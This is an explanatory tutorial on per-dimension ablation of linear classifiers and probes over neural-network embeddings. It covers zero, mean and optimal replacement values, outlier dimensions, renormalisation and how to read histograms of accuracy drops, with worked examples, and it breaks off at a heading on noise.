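# Per-dimension ablation: testing which embedding dimensions a linear classifier uses

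## What is per-dimension ablation, and what question does it answer?

Per-dimension ablation tests which dimensions of an embedding a linear classifier depends on. An analyst sets one dimension to zero in every example's embedding, measures how much accuracy the classifier loses, restores the dimension, and repeats this for each of the other dimensions. A histogram of the accuracy losses shows whether a few of them stand out.

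An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent an input, such as a sentence or an image. Each position in the list is a dimension. Small word embeddings have 50 dimensions, while the internal layers of a large language model produce lists of several thousand numbers. The network learns these values in training, and nobody assigns a meaning to each dimension in advance. We therefore need an experiment to find out whether, for example, dimension 212 of a sentence embedding matters for a given task.

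### The classifier and its accuracy

A linear classifier turns the list into a decision by weighted addition. It has one weight wⱼ for each dimension and a constant b, called the intercept. For an embedding x, it computes a score:

s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b

With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. With more than two, the classifier has a set of weights and an intercept for each class, and it picks the class with the largest score.

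Training means choosing the weights and intercept that minimise a loss, a measure of error, over a set of labelled examples. In logistic regression, the usual choice, the loss grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. Most practitioners also add a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to keep the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training set. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all of them but seldom makes any exactly zero. L1 regularisation, used in lasso regression, penalises the sum of their absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero.

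The list of nonzero weights from an L1 fit only partly shows which dimensions matter. As Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, the lasso's keeping a variable does not show how much the model relies on it. The size of a weight is also unreliable because it depends on the scale of the dimension. A tiny weight can change the score a lot if the dimension's values run into the hundreds. Ablation avoids both problems by measuring the effect on accuracy directly.

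Accuracy here means held-out accuracy, the share of correct decisions on labelled examples not used in training. A classifier with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set, so its accuracy on that set is little evidence of how well it classifies new examples. Held-out accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), a classifier for grammatical attributes of Latin words scored slightly over 65% on average, but always guessing the most common class would also have scored 65%. Ablating the dimensions of a classifier like that would be pointless, since it has almost no accuracy above the baseline to lose.

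Many of the linear classifiers that people ablate are probes, which are trained on a network's internal activations to test what can be read from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes at many layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in a room. They trained the probes separately from the network so that the probes never influenced it. This lets a probe measure the network without changing it, but it also means that a probe can depend on something the network does not use, a difficulty described below.

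### The procedure

The test needs a set of embeddings with labels, divided into a training part and a held-out part.

1. Train the linear classifier on the training part, then fix its weights and intercept.
2. Record its accuracy A on the held-out part.
3. Set dimension j to 0 in every held-out embedding and leave all the other dimensions as they were.
4. Record the new accuracy, A₋ⱼ.
5. Restore dimension j and go back to step 3 with the next dimension, until every dimension has had its turn.
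6. Plot the drops, A − A₋ⱼ, as a histogram.

If the classifier scores 92% on intact embeddings and 85% with dimension 17 set to zero, the drop for dimension 17 is 7 percentage points. The histogram shows how many dimensions produced a drop of each size but not which ones, so an analyst also keeps a list of the dimensions ranked by drop.

Per-dimension ablation takes little compute. An embedding with 768 dimensions requires one training run and 769 passes over the held-out data, each little more than a matrix multiplication. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used the same idea in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, where they zeroed the dimensions of word embeddings one by one, though they fed the embeddings to a four-layer network and tracked the probability of the correct label instead of accuracy.

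### Why people run it

People usually hope to find that a few dimensions determine the classifier's decision, and there is some reason to expect this. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (Fukuhata and Kano, 2025) fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, and then restricted its final classifier to two dimensions at a time. On a test of telling positive from negative film reviews, the pair that had done best on validation data scored 94.2%, against 94.8% for the whole embedding. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best pair scored 75.1%, against 83.2% for the whole embedding. However, fine-tuning changed the network along with the classifier, so it may have moved the class information into dimensions where the classifier could easily use it, which cannot happen when a classifier is fitted to the output of a frozen network.

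Other evidence suggests that most dimensions are dispensable. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues deleted random dimensions from the output of six text encoders. Removing up to half of them reduced performance by less than 10% across 26 retrieval and classification tasks. Both findings can be true of the same embedding if many dimensions repeat the same information, because many different small sets of dimensions would then each be enough for the task.

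A second reason to run the test is the suspicion that an accurate classifier has learned a shortcut, some other feature of the examples that happens to go with the label, instead of the intended property. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 750 questions, 250 each from benchmarks of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and trained a probe on the activations of the language model Qwen3-14B to tell the types of reasoning apart. It scored 100%. A probe trained to identify the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because each type came from exactly one benchmark and the two sets of labels therefore divided the questions identically.

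Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to subtract from the activations everything that could be predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation. That conclusion is too strong, because source and type of reasoning coincide in this dataset, so subtracting the effect of the source also removes any real difference between the types of reasoning. The experiment establishes that nobody can tell from these 750 questions whether the probe detects the source or the type of reasoning.

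Ablation would partly help here. If it showed that the probe relies on three dimensions, an analyst could check whether their values vary with the number of answer options, which is far easier than checking all 5,120. But the size of the performance drop doesn't show whether a dimension carries reasoning or formatting. To find out, the analyst would need new examples in which the property and the suspected shortcut no longer occur together.

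### Three meanings of "uses"

The sentence "the classifier uses dimension 17" sounds like one claim, but people draw three different conclusions from it:

- The output of this fitted classifier depends on dimension 17.
- Any linear classifier would lose accuracy without dimension 17.
- The network that produced the embedding relies on dimension 17 in its own computation.

A two-dimensional example is enough to separate them. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, imagines a network that stores a yes-or-no label y twice, so that the embedding is (y, y), where y is +1 or −1 equally often. Suppose the fitted classifier has weight 1 on dimension 1, weight 0 on dimension 2 and no intercept, and the later layers take their input only from dimension 2.

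With the full embeddings, the classifier is right every time. Setting dimension 1 to zero makes its score 0 for every example, so it gives them all the same answer and is right half the time. A new classifier trained on the embeddings without dimension 1 puts its weight on dimension 2 and is again right every time. The network itself does not need dimension 1.

| What the analyst does | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
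|---|---|---|
| Zeroes it, classifier unchanged | Accuracy falls by 50 points | No change |
| Removes it and trains a new classifier | No change | No change |
| Zeroes it inside the running network | No change | The network loses the label |

So this classifier depends completely on dimension 1, although no linear classifier needs that dimension and the network ignores it. If the later layers took their input from dimension 1 instead, the bottom row would be reversed and the two rows above it would not change. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish these two cases from the classifier alone.

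### Which test answers which question

The procedure above, with the weights held fixed, measures how much the fitted classifier depends on a dimension. The resulting loss of accuracy is the fixed-weight drop. Fisher and colleagues call the general quantity *model reliance* and measure it somewhat differently. They give each example another example's value for the variable instead of setting it to zero, which destroys the variable's connection with the label but keeps its usual range. They then divide the loss after this change by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss.

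A dimension can be informative even if its fixed-weight drop is zero. In the example, dimension 2 has a drop of zero, but a classifier could reach perfect accuracy using it alone. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) makes the more general point that a feature with great predictive value can look unimportant merely because a given algorithm gives it a minor role.

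To learn whether any linear classifier would lose accuracy without dimension j, the analyst has to remove the dimension and retrain. If Bⱼ is the held-out accuracy of the retrained classifier, the refit drop is A − Bⱼ. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of measurement *algorithm reliance*. They distinguish it from model reliance because it compares two models, and so does not measure how much either one relies on the variable.

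The refit drop tests whether a dimension is necessary for good linear classification. A classifier retrained without dimension j is equivalent to a linear classifier on all the dimensions with weight 0 on j. If it does just as well as the original, at least one good classifier doesn't use the dimension, so the dimension is not necessary. If even the best classifier without dimension j falls short by more than some tolerance, every classifier within that tolerance must give the dimension a non-zero weight. Retraining takes more compute, since 768 dimensions require 768 extra training runs, but this is usually practical for a linear classifier on stored embeddings.

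Statisticians have a closely related distinction. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call the importance of a variable in a fitted model *extrinsic*. They call it *intrinsic* when it belongs to the population from which the data came: the expected loss of the best possible predictor without the variable, minus that of the best possible predictor with it. Intrinsic importance can never be negative, because a predictor that has the variable is free to ignore it. (Their best predictor may be nonlinear. For the question here, the comparison is between the best linear ones.)

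A measured refit drop only estimates this kind of quantity, and it can be inaccurate because both classifiers are trained on limited data. It can even be negative. For squared-error loss, Zhao and Williamson show that the importance measured from two fitted models equals the intrinsic importance plus the reduced model's mean squared distance from its own optimum, minus the full model's mean squared distance from its optimum. A poorly trained reduced model therefore makes a variable look more necessary than it is. Better training and more data shrink this error, but they do not remove the difference between the fixed-weight drop and the refit drop. In the example, the classifier is already perfect, and the two drops for dimension 1 still differ by 50 points.

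Neither drop shows whether the network relies on the dimension. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to training the network and the probe separately. The network learns its task first and then only generates embeddings for the probe, so the probe's performance reflects what the embeddings contain, not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that an embedding can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer accesses.

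Testing whether the network itself relies on a dimension requires changing that dimension's value while the network runs, then observing the effect on the network's output after the later layers have used the changed value. If the embedding is a text encoder's final output, there are no later layers that could rely on it.

In at least one model, most of the components that a probe weights heavily are not among those that most affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked components of the model's activations by their alignment with the probe's weights, and then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 components, well above the 0.6 expected by chance. These components were patterns spread over many dimensions,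 extracted by a second network, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for single dimensions.

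## What does setting one dimension to zero do to a linear classifier?

A linear classifier only multiplies and adds, so we can calculate exactly what happens to each example when a dimension goes to zero. Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Dimension j adds the product wⱼxⱼ to the score, and this product is its *contribution*. Setting xⱼ to zero removes the contribution and changes nothing else:

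s₋ⱼ = s − wⱼxⱼ

Whether the decision changes depends on the margin, m = y·s, which is the score multiplied by the true label. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. After ablation it becomes

m₋ⱼ = m − y·wⱼxⱼ

The quantity y·wⱼxⱼ is positive when the dimension pushes the score towards the correct label and negative when it pushes the other way. A correctly classified example goes wrong only if the dimension's push towards the correct label was larger than the margin. A misclassified example comes right only if the dimension was pushing the score the wrong way by more than the score's distance from zero. Leaving exact ties aside, the accuracy drop is the difference between the two:

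A − A₋ⱼ = (share with 0 < m < y·wⱼxⱼ) − (share with y·wⱼxⱼ < m < 0)

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has weights 5, 1 and 2 on its three dimensions and no intercept. The table gives six examples and their margins before and after each ablation. A negative margin means the classifier gets that example wrong.

| Example | Label | Embedding | Intact margin | Dimension 1 zeroed | Dimension 2 zeroed | Dimension 3 zeroed |
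|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | (0.1, 2, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | +1 | (0.1, 3, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| C | +1 | (0.1, −1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | (0.1, −3, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| E | −1 | (−0.1, −1, 1) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| F | −1 | (−0.1, −2, −0.5) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct | | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Example A has a score of 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1.5. Zeroing dimension 2 lowers the score by 2, to −0.5, so the classifier now gets A wrong.

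Dimension 1 has the largest weight, but zeroing it does not change accuracy. Its values are so small that it never changes a score by more than 0.5, and every correct example has a margin of at least 1.5. Dimension 2 has the smallest weight, yet zeroing it lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points because A and D are then misclassified. Zeroing dimension 3 also leaves accuracy unchanged, but it changes two decisions, making C incorrect and E correct. Accuracy can therefore stay the same however many decisions change, as long as the gains and losses balance.

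### Why accuracy drops do not add up

Changes in score add up across dimensions, so zeroing dimensions 2 and 3 together changes each score by the sum of the two separate changes. Accuracy drops do not add up, because accuracy changes only when an example's margin crosses zero. In the table, zeroing dimension 2 reduces the number of correctly classified examples by two, but zeroing dimension 3 does not reduce it, and neither does zeroing both. With both zeroed, the classifier uses only dimension 1 and gets every example right except D.

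Zeroing two dimensions together can also reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from zeroing each alone. Suppose two dimensions each add 1 to an example's margin for the correct label, and the rest of the score subtracts 0.5, for a margin of 1.5. Zeroing either dimension leaves 0.5, so the classification stays correct, but zeroing both leaves −0.5. The drops in a histogram are therefore not shares of the classifier's accuracy and need not add up to it.

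Because score changes add up, an analyst can compute every ablation without rerunning the classifier, using one table of products with a row for each example, a column for each dimension, and wⱼxⱼ in each cell. The sum of a row plus the intercept is that example's intact score. Subtracting one or more cells from this score gives the score with those dimensions zeroed. For 5,000 examples and 768 dimensions, the table has 3.84 million cells, which an ordinary laptop can fill in well under a second.

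The products in the table often largely cancel, with large positive contributions offsetting large negative ones. The last step of a language model is a linear calculation of this kind that scores each possible next word. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split these scores into contributions from the model's internal components in eighteen models. The contributions against the predicted word added up to a median of seven times the net total in its favour. Counting contributions by absolute size suggested that thousands of components were behind each prediction, while measuring them against the net total suggested dozens. With this much cancellation, a single contribution can be larger than the entire score.

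### Margin and log-loss as finer measures

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes in steps. With 1,000 held-out examples, the smallest possible non-zero drop is 0.1 percentage points, and many dimensions will show no drop or one so small that it could be sampling noise. Two other measures respond to every change in the classifier's score.

The first is the average margin, which falls by wⱼ times the average of y·xⱼ when dimension j is set to zero. When the classes are equally common, this drop equals wⱼ times half the difference between the dimension's two class means. In the example, the average margin is 2.00, and the three dimensions account for 0.33, 1.67 and 0.00 of it. Unlike accuracy drops, these amounts add up to the total. But the average margin treats an example far from the boundary the same as one whose prediction is close to flipping.

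The second measure is log-loss, which logistic regression minimises in training. For one example with margin m, it is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). It changes quickly with the margin when the example is wrong or nearly wrong, and hardly at all when the margin is large and positive. Dimensions 1 and 3 tied on accuracy, but zeroing them affects log-loss differently. Zeroing dimension 1 raises the average loss from 0.27 to 0.36, so the dimension was helping a little. Zeroing dimension 3 lowers it to 0.24, so the classifier does slightly better without it on these six examples.

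A few confident errors can dominate log-loss. An example with a margin of −10 has a loss of about 10, while an example with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.69. Accuracy and log-loss can therefore disagree about which ablation does more damage. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced 90% of the neurons in the attention layers of Mistral 7B, a language model, either with zero or with each neuron's average. Average values gave more correct predictions than zeros (10.8% against 9.5%) but also a higher loss (6.87 against 6.75). It makes sense to report both measures.

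Analysts can compare the ablated classifier's decisions with the true labels, as accuracy does, or with its decisions before ablation. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, made the second kind of comparison for a language model. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to see how much the model's predictions changed, whether or not they got worse. For a linear classifier, the simplest such measure is the share of decisions that change. Zeroing dimension 3 changes two of the six decisions, as many as zeroing dimension 2, so by this measure the classifier depends on both equally.

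### Ranking dimensions by weight

The zero-ablation drop does not depend on a dimension's scale. If we multiply a dimension's values by 1,000 and divide its weight by 1,000, every contribution stays the same, and so does the drop. Ranking dimensions by weight is easier because the weights are already available, but this rescaling could change the ranking.

Multiplying the weight's absolute value by the dimension's standard deviation also removes the dependence on scale. The result, |wⱼ|σⱼ, is the standard deviation of the dimension's contribution to the score, which measures how much the dimension typically moves the score from one example to another. It doesn't measure whether the movement is toward the correct class or whether it occurs on examples with small margins.

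| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.47 | 2.13 | 1.25 |
| Accuracy drop when zeroed | 0 | 33 points | 0 |
| Fall in average margin | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Rise in log-loss | 0.09 | 0.54 | −0.03 |

Ranking the dimensions by weight alone puts the most important one last. Multiplying each weight by the dimension's standard deviation puts that dimension first, but ranks dimension 3 above dimension 1, although dimension 3 moves scores in the wrong direction about as much as in the right one.

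The same mismatch appears at a larger scale in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), which trains a probe on a 5,376-dimensional internal state of a language model to decide when the model should stop revising an answer. The probe is a small nonlinear network, so its dimensions are ranked by combining the weights of two layers. The experiment started with the 761 highest-ranked dimensions and zeroed them one after another, beginning with the lowest-ranked, restoring a dimension only if zeroing it changed the probe's results. This left 107 dimensions, of which only 43 were in the top 100 by weight and 21 ranked between 500 and 761. Another order of removal might have left a different set, but in this order 57 of the top 100 could be zeroed without changing the probe's results.

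In a linear classifier, adding one unit to xⱼ always adds wⱼ to the score. A linear probe's weight is not an exact guide to how ablation will change the underlying network. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated single features, which were patterns extracted by a second network, in four set-ups built on public language models. Among ablations that had any effect, the change implied by a linear probe had the right sign in only 17–35% of cases.

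### More than two classes

With several classes, dimension j has a separate weight for each class, so zeroing it can change all the scores at once. Only differences between scores affect the decision. If c is the true class and k is a rival, zeroing the dimension reduces c's lead over k by (w_cj − w_kj)xⱼ, and a correctly classified example becomes misclassified if this reduction exceeds c's lead over k for any rival k. Zeroing a dimension that has the same weight for every class therefore changes no decisions, however large the weight is. Ablation can also move an example from one wrong class to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Overall accuracy can understate how much a dimension matters to one class. With 20 equally common classes, zeroing a dimension that is essential for recognising one class and irrelevant to the others can lower accuracy by at most 5 points, so it helps to compute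 the drop for each class separately.

### Why zero can be the wrong replacement

Some embedding dimensions are never zero. Setting one of these to zero can make a classifier much less accurate even if the dimension gives it almost no useful information, so we can't always treat zero as "no information", as we have so far.

Suppose dimension j has weight 1 and its values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The intercept is −10. The other dimensions together contribute between −3 and +3, and the sign of their total matches the label in nearly every example. Before ablation, dimension j's contribution and the intercept roughly cancel, so the other dimensions determine the sign of the score. Setting dimension j to zero leaves the intercept in place, so every score falls by about 10 and becomes negative, and the classifier puts every example in the same class. If the classes are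 equally common, accuracy falls to 50%. A histogram of accuracy drops by dimension would show dimension j as the most important, even though it carries almost no information about the class.

Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the value with its average, here 10. Scores then change by about 0.1, and only examples that were almost on the boundary can flip. To see why, split the contribution into two parts:

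wⱼxⱼ = wⱼμⱼ + wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

The first part is the same for every example, so it acts as part of the intercept. The second part varies between examples and is the only part that can help the classifier tell them apart. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the second. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction for attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model.

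More generally, replacing xⱼ with any constant a gives the score s − wⱼxⱼ + wⱼa. The last term is the same for every example, so in a two-class linear classifier the choice of a only changes the intercept. If zero and mean ablation give different drops in performance, the difference comes entirely from the position of the decision threshold.

Standardising the data makes zero ablation and mean ablation identical. It replaces each dimension x with z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the dimension's mean and σ is its standard deviation. The mean of z is zero, so setting z to zero is mean ablation. The same classifier then has weight wσ on z and intercept b + wμ. In the example, the weight becomes 0.1 and the intercept becomes −10 + 10 = 0. The classifier's decisions are unchanged, but its zero-ablation drop has gone from nearly 50 points to almost none. The effect of zero ablation therefore depends on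 where a dimension's zero is, though not on the dimension's units.

An analyst who standardises should use the training data's means and standard deviations for the held-out data too. Converting a trained classifier to take standardised inputs leaves its decisions unchanged, but training on standardised data with a penalty on large weights generally produces a different classifier, because the penalty applies to the rescaled weights.

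Offsets can also build up over many dimensions. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* tested a stopping probe by keeping only its highest-weighted dimensions and setting the rest to zero. With the probe controlling when it stopped, the language model answered 117 of 198 science questions correctly, whether the probe used all 5,376 dimensions or only the top 761. With the top 1,500, it answered only 99 correctly. The probe using all the dimensions stopped the model too early in 4 cases and never let it continue past a correct answer. With the top 1,500, the probe never stopped the model too early but let it continue past a correct answer in 22 cases. According to the paper, the dimensions ranked 1,000 to 1,500 shifted the threshold, and lower-ranked dimensions normally compensated for this shift. The errors with the top 1,500 all go in one direction, which fits this explanation. Repeating the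 test with mean ablation would check it, at least for the part of the shift that is constant across inputs.

### Outlier dimensions

Embeddings from real networks often have a few *outlier dimensions*, whose values are far larger than the rest. In the final layer of the language model XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found one dimension with a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Even if a classifier gave this dimension a weight of only 0.05, zeroing it would shift every score by about 9.

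Researchers first noticed outlier dimensions because removing them damaged models. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few of them, less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, significantly disrupted BERT and related models. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked these dimensions to how often words appear in the training text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that some extreme values inside these models act as constants. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical value was about 0.2. Setting four such values to zero in one layer cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. This is the intercept problem in a working model, because accuracy depended on the values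 being large and hardly at all on their variation.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on many more models, measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing the extreme values with their means was harmless in almost every model. The effect of replacing them with zeros varied enormously, raising perplexity from 5 to 26,000,000 in Mistral-7B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. The researchers found no clear way to predict which models zeros would harm.

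Sun and colleagues' extreme values occur only at certain words, such as the first in a text, whereas an outlier dimension is large for many words. In LLaMA2-7B, none of the 10 outlier dimensions they identified contained the extreme values. If an analyst makes a text embedding by averaging over words, a single value of 2,557 adds about 26 to the average in a 100-word text but only about 2.6 in a 1,000-word text. Even if the value at the first word were the same in every text, that dimension of the embedding would therefore vary with text length, and a classifier could use it as a shortcut if length correlated with the label.

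Outlier dimensions remain common in recent models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports extreme values in every trained transformer examined so far, although it cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers through a different training algorithm. Not all outlier dimensions are nearly constant. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the single most variable dimension held about 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five about 19%. Mean ablation removes this variation but keeps the dimension's average value, so the average alone cannot explain a large drop under mean ablation. The title of *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) indicates that some outlier dimensions carry class information.

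Outliers may matter much less in the finished embeddings of text encoders. Takeshita and colleagues studied six encoders, which had between 1 and 32 outlier dimensions each. In five of them, removing the outliers affected performance about as much as removing the same number of ordinary dimensions, and in the sixth, removing the outliers gave slightly better results. But the task was ranking documents, which involves no fitted intercept for an outlier to cancel against, so these results don't rule out the intercept problem in a classifier trained on the same embeddings.

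Takeshita and colleagues deleted dimensions instead of zeroing them because, they argued, zero may affect some dimensions more than others. For a classifier with fixed weights, deleting and zeroing give the same result, because either way the dimension adds nothing to the classifier's sum. Deleting a dimension avoids the problem only if the classifier is then retrained or at least given a new intercept.

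### Renormalising after ablation

Many pipelines scale each embedding to length 1 before using it. If the ablation comes after this step, everything above still applies. If the pipeline rescales the embedding again after the ablation, the other dimensions change too. Each is multiplied by

‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² − xⱼ²)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the embedding, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For an ordinary dimension this factor is almost exactly 1. In an embedding with 768 values of equal size, it is 1.0007. For the XLNet outlier it is about 8.5, because that one dimension accounts for nearly all of the length.

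Renormalising an embedding after ablation multiplies its remaining values by a positive factor. This doesn't change the decisions of a classifier with no intercept, but if there is an intercept, the remaining dimensions now count 8.5 times as much relative to it, and the accuracy drop reflects both this change and the loss of dimension j. Renormalising also means that the score changes from ablating dimensions separately no longer add up to the change from ablating them together. To find out what the fitted classifier depends on, an analyst should normalise the embeddings once, before ablation, and not rescale them afterwards.

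Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two embeddings are, divides by their lengths, so it renormalises them automatically. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from XLNet's final layer and compared similarities before and after. The new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. But when they zeroed dimensions while the models were running, the dimensions that dominated similarity did not dominate the models' predictions.

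### Choosing the best constant

Zero can mislead, and the mean is only one of many alternatives. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson argue that the best constant is the one that hurts the model's performance least. They ask how well a model could have performed without a given component. A replacement value can hurt performance in two ways. *Deletion* takes away information the model needed, and only this loss reflects how important the component was. *Spoofing* adds false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training data.

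They illustrate the difference with a model that uses a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information disappears, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a log-loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes the value that belongs to the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and its loss is infinite.

*Optimal ablation* replaces the component with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss. Any replacement that does not depend on the input, such as zero, the mean or a random draw from other examples, deletes all of the component's information, so any loss beyond that of a* must come from spoofing. No such replacement can do better than a*, because a* is the best constant and the expected loss from a random draw is an average of the losses from different constants.

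Li and Janson tested these methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using sentences for it to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. Optimal ablation always has the lowest loss because they chose its constant to minimise that loss, but the gap didn't have to be this large. They also compared each method with a more careful one that swaps in values from the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to that method, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

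Optimal ablation is much simpler for a linear classifier than for a deep network. The constant only sets the intercept, so finding a* means keeping the other weights and choosing the best new intercept. In a deep network, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. With a two-class linear classifier, an analyst only needs to search over one number for each dimension, using the training data.

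In the six examples, replacing dimension 2 with zero or with its mean, −0.33, leaves three classified correctly. Replacing it with 1 leaves four, because A is classified correctly again and nothing else changes. No other constant does better. So half of the 33-point drop in accuracy from zeroing came from a badly placed threshold, and half came from lost information that no threshold could restore.

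Li and Janson also show that the mean is the best constant when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error. A linear classifier's score depends linearly on each dimension, so mean ablation changes the scores less, in squared error, than replacing the dimension with any other constant. Mean ablation doesn't always give the best accuracy or log-loss, as dimension 2 shows.

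Optimal ablation chooses a new intercept for each ablation. The intercept is part of the fitted classifier, so this slightly retrains it, which is arguably a drawback when the question is what this particular classifier depends on. Mean ablation avoids this because it uses no labels and optimises nothing. I would therefore use mean ablation by default and optimal ablation to check the largest drops.

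Later comparisons suggest that the choice of replacement value often matters little, though it sometimes matters a lot. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the values of half of Mistral's attention neurons, accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros and to 50% with means. Most of the neurons had values centred near zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. Accuracy was 51% with each neuron's most common value, the replacement they proposed, but only 18% to 27% with values taken from random inputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that its ranking of attention heads in GPT-2 was stable under four types of replacement, including zero and the mean. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished the groups of heads being studied. It treated a large effect only as evidence that removing the heads completely harms the model's performance.

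For a linear classifier, the table of products already contains the zero-ablation scores, and adding wⱼμⱼ to column j turns them into mean-ablation scores. If zeroing a dimension causes a large drop but replacing it with its mean causes almost none, the classifier is using that dimension as part of its intercept.

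## How should the histogram of accuracy drops be read?

A histogram of accuracy drops often has one of three shapes, or a mixture of them: a tall bar at zero with a few large drops far to the right, a single hump of tiny drops, or a hump that stretches well below zero. A negative drop means the classifier was more accurate without the dimension.

### A spike at zero with a few large drops

Suppose 764 of 768 dimensions have accuracy drops within 0.1 percentage points of zero, and the other four have drops of 3, 4, 6 and 9 points. The fitted classifier depends on those four, unless a poor replacement value caused the large drops. Replacing each dimension with its mean would reveal whether it did.

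The histogram is much weaker evidence about the other 764 dimensions. A dimension can have a drop of zero because its weight is tiny, because zeroing it corrects as many decisions as it spoils, or because another dimension duplicates its information. Hundreds of dimensions may also each contribute too little to flip many decisions alone but have a large effect together. So the spike at zero doesn't show that the four dimensions would be enough by themselves.

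### A mass of tiny drops

A simple model shows why a classifier can rely on many dimensions even when every drop is tiny.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier uses 768 equally informative dimensions to separate two equally common classes with 90% accuracy. Each dimension has a mean of δ in class +1 and −δ in class −1. Within each class, its values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, independently of the other dimensions. The best linear classifier then gives every dimension the same weight, say 1, and has no intercept.

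An example's margin is the sum of 768 independent terms, each with mean δ and standard deviation 1. The sum has mean 768δ and standard deviation √768. The classifier is right when the margin is positive, so

accuracy = Φ(768δ / √768) = Φ(δ√768)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since Φ(1.2816) = 0.90, δ must be 1.2816/√768, or about 0.046. The two classes barely differ on any single dimension. With k dimensions left, accuracy is Φ(1.2816·√(k/768)).

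| Dimensions left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 768 | 90.0% |
| 767 | 89.985% |
| 384 | 81.8% |
| 192 | 73.9% |
| 77 | 65.8% |
| 1 | 51.8% |

Removing one dimension lowers accuracy by about 0.015 percentage points, or one example in 6,800, while removing half of them lowers it by 8.2 points. Every bar in the histogram would sit almost exactly at zero, even though the classifier relies only on these 768 dimensions and weights them equally. Retraining would not change these figures, because equal weights would still be best for the remaining dimensions.

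By the same arithmetic, the dimensions in a spike at zero can together matter as much as one that stands out. If the dimensions differ in how informative they are, the best classifier's accuracy is Φ(√(Σⱼ δⱼ²)). Suppose one dimension supplies half of that sum of squares and the other 767 share the rest equally. Removing the strong dimension lowers accuracy from 90% to 81.8%, while removing any one of the others lowers it by about 0.007 points. The histogram therefore shows one dimension at 8.2 points and 767 that appear to be at zero, yet removing those 767 together also lowers accuracy to 81.8%.

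### How much of a drop is noise?

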